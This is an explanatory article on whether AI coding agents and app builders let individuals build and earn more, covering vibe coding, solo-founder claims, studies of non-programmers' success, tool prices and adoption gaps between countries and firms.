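# Does wider access to AI tools give individuals more leverage, and how fast can industries adjust to new builders?

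## What does it mean to say that AI gives individuals more leverage?

AI coding tools write software from instructions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text, including computer code, from enormous amounts of it. Since about 2021 these tools have grown from aids that finish a programmer's line into agents that carry out whole tasks, and several companies now sell versions to people who have never programmed. Technologists and investors often say the tools give individuals more *leverage*, meaning, loosely, that one person can now do what used to take a team. People still disagree about whether the extra software turns into products that people use and pay for, and about how quickly established industries can adjust to so many new builders.

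### Who made the claim

Much of the vocabulary comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla. On 2 February 2025 he posted a short description of "vibe coding", the practice of making software by telling an AI what is wanted and accepting its code without reading it closely. He wrote that he spoke to the tool aloud, hardly touched the keyboard and tried to forget that the code existed, according to the text preserved in O'Toole (2025), *Word*, a note to a mailing list on the history of words. Within weeks the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) complained that people were already using the term for every kind of programming with AI help. The distinction matters because a professional who reads and tests each change may use the same model as an amateur who reads nothing, and the results of one are weak evidence about the other.

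Karpathy made the fuller argument in *Power to the people* (7 April 2025). Electricity, computers and satellite navigation all started with governments or armies, then spread to corporations and finally to ordinary people. Karpathy argued that language models have reversed this order because they do passable but fallible work across a very wide range of subjects. An organisation already employs lawyers, engineers and marketers, so a model makes it somewhat better at what it could do before. An individual is expert in one thing at most, so passable work in twenty other fields lets that person do things that were previously out of reach. Karpathy added that the argument holds while the best models are cheap and everyone gets much the same one, and weakens once large organisations can pay for better ones.

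Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0* summarizes a June 2025 talk by Karpathy as saying that everyone who speaks a natural language is now a programmer, and that programming no longer requires years of studying computer science.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast, that a founder would reach a billion-dollar valuation without hiring any employees. Fortune (2024) reported that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the first year this would happen. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted at the company's developer conference in May 2025 that it would happen in 2026. The forecast extends an older trend of very small companies reaching such valuations. Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, noted that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for roughly $1 billion in 2012.

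Probably no one has won the bet, though that depends on how strictly one reads the terms. The usual candidate is Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. According to The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother)* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, Medvi made $401 million in sales in 2025 and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026. It had two employees, the founder Matthew Gallagher and his younger brother. Altman wrote to the Times that he appeared to have won, and Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman’s prediction has come through* (2026) counted the two brothers as one person.

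The objections are serious. Medvi has contractors as well as a second employee, and no investor has valued it. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* pointed out that the billion-dollar figure is a revenue projection and doubted that the revenue would last. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* cited a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration about Medvi's labelling and its claims for the drugs, and press reports that its advertising used invented doctors and altered before-and-after pictures. If those reports are right, some of the growth came from deception rather than efficiency.

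Polsia fits the terms better. It sells an AI "co-founder" that is supposed to run a business by itself, and its founder, Ben Broca, has no employees. In May 2026 investors valued it at $250 million, a quarter of the $1 billion target. Schneider (2026), in *The Closest Thing Yet to Sam Altman's One-Person Unicorn*, could find no higher figure for a truly solo company. In November 2026, International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) still presented a one-person company as a future possibility, and its headline was about a million-dollar company rather than a billion-dollar one.

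### The counter-claim

The opposing view is that coordination and transition costs limit how fast things change, and that building was never the main constraint. *Coordination costs* are the time and money people spend dividing work, communicating and fitting the parts together. *Transition costs* are the one-time costs of retraining, redesigning work, and losing the value of old skills and equipment.

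In his essay, Karpathy argues that individuals benefit first because organisations face more obstacles. An organisation has to fit a new tool into old computer systems, security rules, regulation and legal risk, with little room for error. It also has to retrain a scattered workforce while managers defend their territory. These obstacles are an equally good reason to expect the economy as a whole to change slowly, because most people work inside organisations and most products pass through them.

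Medvi is evidence for both sides. Gallagher used AI to write the code and the website, produce the advertisements and answer customers, and the launch cost $20,000. That is a very large gain in what one person can build. But two outside platforms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supplied the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and regulatory compliance, and as the business grew Gallagher took on a law firm, an accounting firm, media agencies and two contract engineers. A headcount of two excludes all of that labour. Gallagher had also run a company before, a wristwatch subscription service with 60 staff that never made a profit. The two ventures differed in their use of AI, but also in demand, since many Americans wanted cheap weight-loss drugs in late 2024. A single case cannot show which difference mattered more.

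Maor Shlomo's experience supports the same conclusion and is less controversial. Working alone, Shlomo took four months to build Base44, a service that turns descriptions into working software, and sold it to the website company Wix for $80 million in June 2025. He told Nolan that he sold partly because a global product needed consumer marketing skills that he lacked. Until the sale, he had been setting an alarm every two or three hours at night to check that the servers were running. J.P. Eggers of New York University's business school found a different shortcoming when his MBA students tried to create start-ups with AI agents. The agents carried out separate tasks well, but nobody in the room knew enough about each field to judge the work. The students lacked *domain expertise*, working knowledge of the problem that a product is meant to solve, such as an accountant's knowledge of month-end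 accounts. A person can have it without being able to program, which is one reason to expect some newcomers to do much better than others.

If transition costs are holding back AI's effects, the delay should shrink as people retrain and firms reorganise. But coordination costs recur with every project, so they would keep limiting output unless AI lets people work in smaller groups.

### Three meanings of leverage

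Here, *leverage* means what one person can achieve per hour of their own work. "Achieve" can mean building things, finishing things that get used, or earning income, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings. Karpathy's essay is about what people can make and do, while Altman's bet is about the market value of what a founder owns, which is much closer to income, so evidence for one does not establish the other.

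A simple identity connects them:

income per person = things built per person × share released × users per release × income kept per user

A *release* is a version of a program packaged and published for others to use. "Income kept" is what remains after costs such as advertising, platform fees and AI bills. The equation is true by arithmetic because each factor's denominator cancels the numerator of the factor before it. Dividing both sides by hours worked gives leverage in the income sense.

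A hypothetical accountant writes small bookkeeping programs in the evenings and sells them to other accountants. She works the same number of hours after she starts using AI as before.

| | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs built in a year | 2 | 10 | × 5 |
| Share released | 50% | 40% | × 0.8 |
| Users per release | 200 | 100 | × 0.5 |
| Income kept per user | $30 | $15 | × 0.5 |
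| Income for the year | $6,000 | $6,000 | × 1 |

With AI, the accountant builds five times as many programs. She abandons some of them as experiments, so her releases rise only from one to four. Other accountants use the same tools to publish similar programs, so each of hers attracts fewer users, and her total only doubles, from 200 to 400. Competition pushes the price down, and she now pays for AI. Her leverage has grown fivefold if measured by programs built, twofold if measured by users, and not at all if measured by income.

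The later factors don't have to fall, since better programs might attract more users each, or she might find a neglected group of customers with nothing else to buy. But they sometimes do. 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Broca lost money on many of Polsia's customers because Anthropic charged by use for the model that handled their requests, until he switched to free Chinese models. Troy Johnston, who runs an AI-written app about credit card benefits and makes about $3,000 a month, worried that others could copy the business as easily as he had created it. Profit can also be much smaller than sales. Medvi's 2025 figures work out to about $1,600 in sales and $260 in profit for each of its 250,000 customers.

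The identity also leaves out some gains. A shop manager who makes a stock-tracking tool for her own shop has no releases or paying users, and an employee's gain reaches them, if at all, through wages. Both may still have gained leverage, in the sense that they finish more things that get used.

### From code to user

Professional software goes through several steps before anyone benefits from it, and researchers usually measure output by counting at one of those steps. A programmer, or an AI, writes code and saves a batch of changes as a *commit*. The programmer then opens a *pull request*, which asks a project's owners to add those commits to the main version. Another person normally reads the changes before they are added. Once the owners have accepted enough changes, they publish a release, which users may or may not install.

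AI acts most directly on writing code. Review still takes someone's attention, and if reviewers cannot keep up, review becomes the *bottleneck*, the step that limits the final output however fast the other steps become. Economists call the part of a gain that reaches the next step its *pass-through*. When pass-through is low, commits can double while releases rise much less.

How much the tools speed up writing code depends on which generation a person uses. The first to spread widely was autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot popularised from 2021. It suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Next came *coding agents*, AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps from an instruction in ordinary language. The earlier ones, such as the Composer feature of the code editor Cursor, which Karpathy was using when he wrote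 the vibe coding post, change several files on request while the developer watches and corrects them. The newest agents work alone, so a person can write an assignment, leave, and return to a finished pull request.

Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy's judgement that coding agents "basically didn’t work" before December 2025 and basically had worked since. This is one practitioner's impression rather than a measurement, but Karpathy had done much to popularise the earlier tools and had no obvious reason to play them down. Findings from 2024 or early 2025 therefore describe weaker tools than the ones people now have.

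*App builders* such as Lovable, Replit and Base44 package an agent with everything else a program needs to run, such as a database and a web address. Their main customers are non-specialists, people who neither work nor trained in software development. With these tools, the middle of the chain can disappear, because the user describes an app, tries it and publishes it without a colleague reading the code. The share released can then be high because nobody checked the work, which is worrying, and a released app may not work well. Karpathy makes a similar distinction. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as crediting vibe coding with raising the floor for everyone, while professionals who direct agents remain responsible for the quality of their software.

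### Absorption

Tools mainly determine the first factor in the identity, while the other three depend on how other people respond. *Absorption* is the process by which users, gatekeepers, firms and workers adjust to a change, and each group can delay it for its own reasons.

Users have to find a product, trust it and give up what they used before, and they have no more time when there are more products. Some also want to talk to a human. Medvi's chatbot transferred customers who asked for a person to Gallagher's own phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls.

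*Gatekeepers* are the people or bodies that check work before others receive it, such as an app store's reviewers or the volunteers who maintain an open-source project. Their workload rises with the number of submissions, whether good or bad. Regulators do a similar job, sometimes after the work has reached people, as the FDA did with Medvi.

Firms have to decide what to buy, what to build and how to reorganise around either, and they face the obstacles on Karpathy's list in doing so. The difficulty varies by industry. Nolan reported that a solo founder is most viable in consumer software, with little regulation and no physical supply chain, and that complex compliance, physical goods or sales to large companies make it harder to work alone. Results from software may therefore overstate what will happen in medicine or manufacturing.

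Workers bear much of the burden of the transition. They must learn the new tools while doing their existing jobs, and employers will pay some of them less for skills that took years to acquire. Retraining can take months or years, even when the software took an afternoon to build.

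## Can people who do not program now build working software?

The first factor in the identity is the number of things a person builds. For people who do not program, this number used to be close to zero, apart from spreadsheets, but AI tools have raised it. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes an education worker with no software background who wanted an app for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, gave it to Google's AI Studio, tested the app it produced and had the tool fix the bugs. She worked in Romanian and needed neither English nor a programming language. But the tool made significant mistakes, and she built the app at the end of an online course in which she had already made more than 20 things with Google's AI.

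One success proves only that this can happen. How often it happens, and to whom, is harder to establish.

### How many people are trying

Lovable, a Swedish app builder, reported more than 70 million projects by September 2026, according to the investor-research site Sacra. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which combines usage data with a survey of users, reports that 80% of builders described their roles as non-technical. Nearly two-thirds worked outside the technology industry, in fields such as education, retail and healthcare.

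These are the company's own figures, and The Next Web pointed out that they are unaudited. "Non-technical" also describes a job rather than a skill, so a designer who once studied computer science could belong to the 80%. Gillespie's (2026) article for the automation company Zapier, *34% of people shipping software using AI tools have no formal programming*, gave a much lower figure, based on training instead of job. Lovable's customers and Zapier's respondents are different groups, so both numbers could be right. Both companies also profit from the impression that anyone can build software.

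According to a customer story on Anthropic's website, Lovable has more than 50 million projects, and its users' apps get more than 600 million visits a month. That averages about 12 monthly visits per project, and the typical project probably gets fewer because a few popular sites usually take most of the traffic. So non-specialists are trying to build software in very large numbers, but these counts don't show how often they succeed, since a project may be anything from a running business to a single forgotten prompt.

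### Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions

The largest body of evidence on success comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It includes only sessions in which a person exchanged messages with the agent, and excludes automated runs and use inside other companies' programs.

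Anthropic had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read and label each transcript. To protect privacy, no researcher read individual transcripts. The model inferred users' occupations from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents they mentioned, and it found enough clues in about 70% of sessions. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer.

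The model also rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or be corrected by it. The rating applies to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it mishandles at month-end.

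A session counted as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one concrete sign of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic excluded the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. With partial successes included, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than software workers. People in software and non-software occupations both improved over the seven months, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

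Expertise at the task mattered more than occupation. The table gives the share of sessions with each outcome, after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript showed evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novice | Higher levels |
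|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate upward) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate upward) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate upward) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. On this evidence, a working grasp of the subject is enough to get most of the benefit.

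Anthropic also had the model list the decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and when the work was finished, but about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions by the agent and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Word count is a poor measure of work, but the difference suggests experts get more building done per instruction.

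### How far the sessions support the conclusion

Anthropic concluded that domain expertise, rather than coding skill, makes people effective with the tool. That would be good news for people who do not program, but there are several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

People outside software occupations may still know how to program. Natural and social scientists are one of the larger groups in the data, and many of them write code regularly. Users also chose the tool, and an accountant who installs Claude Code is probably not a typical accountant. Most non-specialists use something else. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, a third of whom had no formal training or professional experience in programming. Of that third, 78% used ChatGPT and fewer than 6% used Claude in any form. The small gap between occupations therefore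 probably overstates how well non-specialists as a whole do.

The expertise rating also mixes knowledge of the task's subject with knowledge of programming. When the task is to repair a large program, the person who knows it best is a programmer, and Anthropic's example of an expert session involved deep knowledge of a codebase. Adjusting for occupation helps because it compares people outside software with each other, but it can't separate accountants who have never programmed from those who have programmed for years.

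The measures are also somewhat circular, because the same model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and those tests also provide the evidence needed for verified success. Some of the experts' advantage may therefore come from the definitions. I doubt that all of it does, since novices also did worse on partial success, which needs no hard evidence.

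The evidence rule could also lower non-specialists' scores. Programmers habitually commit their code, but an accountant who gets a working script may close the window without leaving evidence that it worked. Anthropic suggested that managers may score well partly because they are more likely to say when they have what they asked for.

Anthropic sells the product and has an interest in the conclusion, although it also published the poor results for novices. A more important limit is that the researchers did not observe what happened after the session ended, and they acknowledged that they could not tell whether people used the code or threw it away. The study therefore provides evidence about leverage in what people build, but little evidence about what they finish and use.

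### Which skills help

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) measured skill directly by testing 100 university students in a Zurich laboratory. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most favorable results.

The students explored three small working web apps, such as a meal planner, and then had to recreate or extend them by writing instructions to an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. One app had uninformative labels so that the model could not guess its features. A grader scored each result without knowing whose work it was. The screen hid the code, so this was vibe coding in Karpathy's original sense. Many customers of app builders work in much the same way. Replit's chief executive, whom Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite,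 has claimed that 75% of its customers never write a line of code.

Each student also took a 12-question test of computer science, a 16-question test of general reasoning, and a writing test in which they explained a technical concept to a non-expert. The researchers then calculated the correlation between each score and performance at vibe coding, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

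| Skill | Correlation with vibe coding score | After allowing for general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| General reasoning | 0.35 | – |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The last column answers an obvious objection, that clever students may simply do better at everything. If *x* is computer science, *y* is vibe coding and *z* is general reasoning, the adjusted correlation is

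(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

The correlation between computer science and reasoning was 0.417, so the correlation for computer science after adjusting for reasoning is (0.386 − 0.417 × 0.352) / √((1 − 0.417²)(1 − 0.352²)), or about 0.28. Computer science still mattered among students who reasoned equally well. The adjusted correlation for writing, 0.19, was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

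These are moderate effects. Computer science and writing together accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores, and computer science contributed roughly twice as much as writing did on its own. The rest came from other differences between students, or from luck.

Students who wrote better essays also wrote clearer prompts, and clearer prompts went with better apps, so writing skill seems to have helped by making prompts clearer. It is less clear why computer science should help people who can't see any code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that students may learn to break a problem into parts, or may pick up vocabulary that makes their requests more exact. The study is correlational, so it cannot establish that teaching either skill would improve the apps.

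The study also had no non-programmers. Every student had passed an introductory computer science course and had used AI for programming, and the difference between some training and none could be larger than any difference within this group. More importantly, the students copied an example, and the software flagged any features they had missed. A non-specialist who starts from a problem at work has no finished version to copy. The study used Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025, and a newer model might also reduce the advantage of either skill.

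### Experiments with beginners and programmers

A direct test would compare how professional programmers and people who had never programmed perform on the same task with the same current model. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran a partial version of this test in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses, and randomly assigned each to work with either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

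The students had first taken a quiz on web programming. Higher scores went with more accurate games among students who had the chatbot, but not among those who had the agent, because nearly everyone with the agent built an accurate game. The agent more or less removed the advantage of knowing how to program, at least for a small, clearly specified game.

But when the researchers asked students about the code they had just submitted, the agent group did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. In both groups, students with better quiz scores understood their code better. In the last task, students had to add features, such as a reset button, without the agent. The agent group did slightly better because it started from better games, but it did worse after the researchers adjusted for that advantage.

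People have less need to understand the code if they can always ask the agent for changes such as the reset button. Balepur and colleagues reply that people still need that understanding during outages, on confidential work, when they hand a program to someone else, and to prevent serious errors. The quiz scores are also weaker evidence about non-specialists than they appear, since these students had coded for more than five years on average and the groups were small.

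Other experiments recruit people closer to real beginners but make a different comparison. Participants in *AppLooper* (2026) rated their programming experience at 1.5 out of 5 on average and built apps from their own ideas, using agents based on Claude Code with the model Agnes 2.5-flash. The study compared two versions of the agent rather than two kinds of user. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) compared a 45-minute lesson on prompting with an ordinary computing lesson for students with little formal experience. Conlon (2026), in *Production with and by AI*, registered a trial in which participants design a web game with a coding agent and sell it to other participants. Unlike the other experiments, this trial includes buyers, but the registry still listed it as ongoing in August.

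### Knowing what to ask for, and noticing when it is wrong

AI tools have removed the barrier of implementation, so people no longer need to know a programming language to turn a clear description into code that runs. Until recently, debugging was a large exception. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cited a vibe coder who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the tool, and concluded that non-professionals would probably struggle to make complex software this way. That conclusion may already be out of date. In Anthropic's data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, although the mix of users and tasks may also have changed.

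Deciding what to build is still up to the person. *Software as Content* (2026) argues that vibe coding requires "product intent", an idea of the program before the conversation starts, which limits the practice to people who already think in terms of software. Someone who copies figures from one system to another every Friday may never think of it as a job for a program. Domain expertise helps, because it includes knowing the rules and exceptions of the work. But many non-developers are not yet using the tools at work, where they have that advantage. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, 65% of the non-developers vibe coded as a hobby and 28% for work, while 69% of the professionals used it for work.

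Checking the result is probably the harder problem. Fawzy and colleagues found that non-developers, novices and professionals had similar views of AI-written code. They thought it was useful but often flawed, and sometimes wrong in ways that are hard to see. But non-developers were more likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code, and more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of finding the error themselves. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never did were non-developers. These habits are self-reported, and the experience categories are rough. A quarter of the respondents whom the researchers could match to an earlier questionnaire had described their experience differently four weeks before.

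Once the researchers accounted for how much people coded without AI, how long they had used the tools and how many hours a week they vibe coded, the labels "non-developer" and "professional" no longer predicted these differences. People who coded more without AI checked more often. This suggests that people learn to check through practice, so non-specialists could learn it too, though perhaps only if they do some programming.

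Even people with training doubt their ability to check code that AI writes. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed students who had to build software with agents. Most of the students had already worked in software development, usually as interns. Of those surveyed, 61% thought they could write instructions that would get the result they wanted, but only 36% thought they could tell whether the code was correct.

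The mistakes can be hard to spot because the program appears to work. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, generated four web apps with each of three systems, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, and made a series of changes to each app. They found 23 distinct failures, and every system had at least one. In all three versions of an image gallery, clicking a thumbnail opened the wrong picture. In Lovable's scheduler for workshop speakers, the list of speakers disappeared when the user reloaded the page. Several rules that worked in the first version vanished after a later request changed something else.

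Asking an AI to find the mistakes helps, but it can miss some. Vir and colleagues planted 30 failures in the apps, and the best model found 26. Their own tool found all 30. It lets users click on parts of the app to state what should happen, then checks the code against those statements. However, the planted failures were of a kind the tool can express, and only 11 of the 23 failures that arose naturally were of that kind.

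Domain expertise helps people catch some of these errors more than others. A shopkeeper would notice a wrong total at the till, and might think to try a discount code on a limited-edition item, a case that broke one of the shopping apps. Knowing the trade helps less with a favourites list that points to different pictures after a reload, because noticing that takes a habit of testing software. It also helps less with security flaws, which may never appear on the screen.

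## Who has access to the tools, and at what cost?

Domain expertise helps only people who can get a tool and pay for it. Karpathy's argument that AI favours individuals depends on the best models staying cheap and much the same for everyone, which people who say AI has "democratised" software usually take for granted. At the end of 2026, this is true of basic tools but not of heavy use of the strongest models.

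### Prices and limits

The two leading coding agents are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each comes with a general subscription and runs on several models. Anthropic's strongest generally available model is Fable, followed by Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. OpenAI's strongest is Astra, followed by Sol and then Luna, a small model for simple work.

The table gives US prices for individuals in late 2026. Most of it comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's help pages, including *Claude Fable models on your plan* and *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The details of OpenAI's two cheapest plans come from Morph, a company that sells software for coding agents.

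| Monthly price | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Not available, though free users can make small apps in the chat window | Luna only, in the desktop app |
| $8 | No such plan | Luna only, in the desktop app |
| $20 | All models, but Fable costs extra | All models, with roughly 5–45 Astra or 15–160 Sol messages every five hours |
| $100 | Five times the $20 allowance, up to half of it on Fable | Larger allowance and no five-hour limit |
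| $200 | Ten times the $20 plan's weekly allowance | Larger again |
| $500 | No such plan | Largest allowance, plus a faster version of Astra |

Anthropic charges $20 per unit of weekly allowance on all three paid plans, so heavier users get no volume discount. The more expensive plans also include Fable and some API credit.

The ranges for the $20 Codex plan are wide because a user can ask for a one-line fix or a change to thirty files in a single message. Morph found a complaint in Codex's public list of reported problems from a subscriber who reported using up a five-hour allowance on Astra in two or three short requests.

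Limits also change often. OpenAI suspended the five-hour limit in July 2026 and brought it back in August, so far only for the $20 plan. In September it stopped selling the $200 plan, then reopened it with a smaller allowance, but later reversed that cut. Someone running a small business on a $20 plan can't be sure how much work it will cover next month.

Prices for a fixed amount of work are falling quickly, however. Morph estimates that reorganising the code in several files cost $2.40 on OpenAI's mid-range model in July and 90 cents on its successor in September.

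### What a month of serious building costs

Companies charge for heavy use of a model by the *token*, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. A task costs the number of tokens the model reads times one price, plus the number it writes times a higher price. Morph estimates that adding a feature which touches three to five files takes 150,000 tokens of reading and 15,000 of writing. Sol costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so the feature costs

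0.15 × $2 + 0.015 × $10 = $0.45.

The same feature costs $2.25 on Astra and about 2 cents on Luna.

If serious building means ten such features a day for 20 days, or 200 a month, it costs $90 on Sol, $450 on Astra and $4.50 on Luna. The Sol cost is close to the price of the $100 plans, which suit this kind of user. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes the company's plan as designed for people who work with Claude frequently. The $20 plans would probably run out, since OpenAI promotes its version as enough for a few focused coding sessions a week.

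The next table compares these costs with three monthly incomes. The incomes are approximate, round figures for a typical worker, not official medians. They use market exchange rates because the companies set most of these prices in dollars.

| Monthly cost | Rich country ($5,000) | Middle-income country ($500) | Poor country ($100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 features on Luna, $4.50 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
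| Entry plan, $20 | 0.4% | 4% | 20% |
| Heavy-use plan, $100 | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| 200 features on Astra, $450 | 9% | 90% | 450% |

The $100 plan costs the worker in the rich country about as much as a modest hobby, but it would take the entire income of the worker in the poor country. Anthropic varies the price of its $20 plan by region, but a regional discount would have to be enormous to offset a fiftyfold difference in income. Cheap models help much more. The worker in the poor country could build with Luna every day for less than 5% of their income, though Luna is a weaker model and will fail more often on difficult work.

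Users pay for failed tasks too. OpenAI warns that a task uses up allowance even if the agent makes a mistake or doesn't finish. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, novices reached verified success about half as often as more knowledgeable users. If their sessions cost the same, novices would pay about twice as much for each success, but their sessions are shorter, so the difference is probably smaller.

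### Use by country and by size of firm

Microsoft publishes the broadest figures on use, which estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. According to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the company starts from anonymised data sent by its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as someone who runs coding agents all day, so the figures set an upper limit on the number of builders. The estimates are probably weakest where most people go online by phone and few use Microsoft's products.

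Microsoft reported that 18.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the second quarter of 2026. Its report covered 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The United States ranked 21st at 33.0%, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first at 73.3%, and Thailand's rate was 13.4%, according to a Thai summary on the news site RYT9 (2026).

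Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) also compares the Global North (roughly the richer countries) with the Global South (roughly the poorer ones) and describes a widening divide between them.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
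| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the North and the South widened by two percentage points, but the ratio hardly changed, and in the latest quarter use grew by a slightly larger percentage in the South. Use is growing at similar rates in both, but from a higher starting point in the North. If that continues, the gap in percentage points will keep widening until the North has few people left to start using the tools.

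Anthropic's figures cover only its own chatbot, but they measure how much people use it rather than whether they have tried it. Its index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so 1 means average use. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. How much people use AI seems to vary far more between countries than whether they use it at all. Total use can be misleading. By January 2026, India was among the five countries with the most Claude use, mainly because so many people live there.

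Income explains much of this pattern. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per person had 0.7% higher use per person, so a country ten times as rich would have about five times the use. However, Strauss (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the relationship breaks down among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Cheaper subscriptions might therefore raise use in those countries less than the global trend implies. Internet connections, languages and the kinds of jobs people do could matter as much as price.

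People in poor countries also use the tools differently. Anthropic (2026) found that the share of use devoted to coursework was highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per person, while the share devoted to personal use was highest in rich ones. Students may become builders later, but coursework rarely produces software that other people use. Within the United States, however, the gaps between states in use per person were shrinking and could close in two to five years if the trend lasts.

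Official surveys find a similar divide between large and small firms. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found in 2024 that 41% of companies with at least 250 employees used some form of AI, compared with 11% of those with 10 to 49. Adoption has risen since. The survey includes older AI systems that read documents or recognise images, and it counts a large firm as a user even if only one department uses AI. The headline figures exclude firms with fewer than ten employees, including one-person businesses.

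### Models that companies hold back

Access to some AI tools depends on approval as well as money. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone on a paid plan can use it. Mythos is open only to organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply and are approved.

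This split exists because a model that can find a security flaw for its owner to fix can also find it for a thief, and because a company can check the purposes of a few hundred organisations much more easily than those of millions of subscribers. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announcing that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

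These restrictions give an advantage to those who still have access. An approved security company can use Mythos to search its products for security flaws, while a solo developer with the same need has to use Fable, whose safeguards may refuse some of the work. Organisations with legal departments and established reputations are likely to get approval more easily. During a pause, Anthropic's own staff may be able to use models that no customer can buy. Amodei limited this advantage a little by committing Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

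The restrictions probably matter little to most people who use app builders, because they can build something like a booking system without Mythos. They matter more to someone who wants to start a security or biotechnology company alone. Approval schemes are also spreading beyond those two fields. OpenAI requires approval for a version of Astra set up for legal work, which could affect a lawyer who wants to build tools for other lawyers.

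### Open-weight models

The main alternative is an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it without a subscription or permission. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the strongest closed ones.

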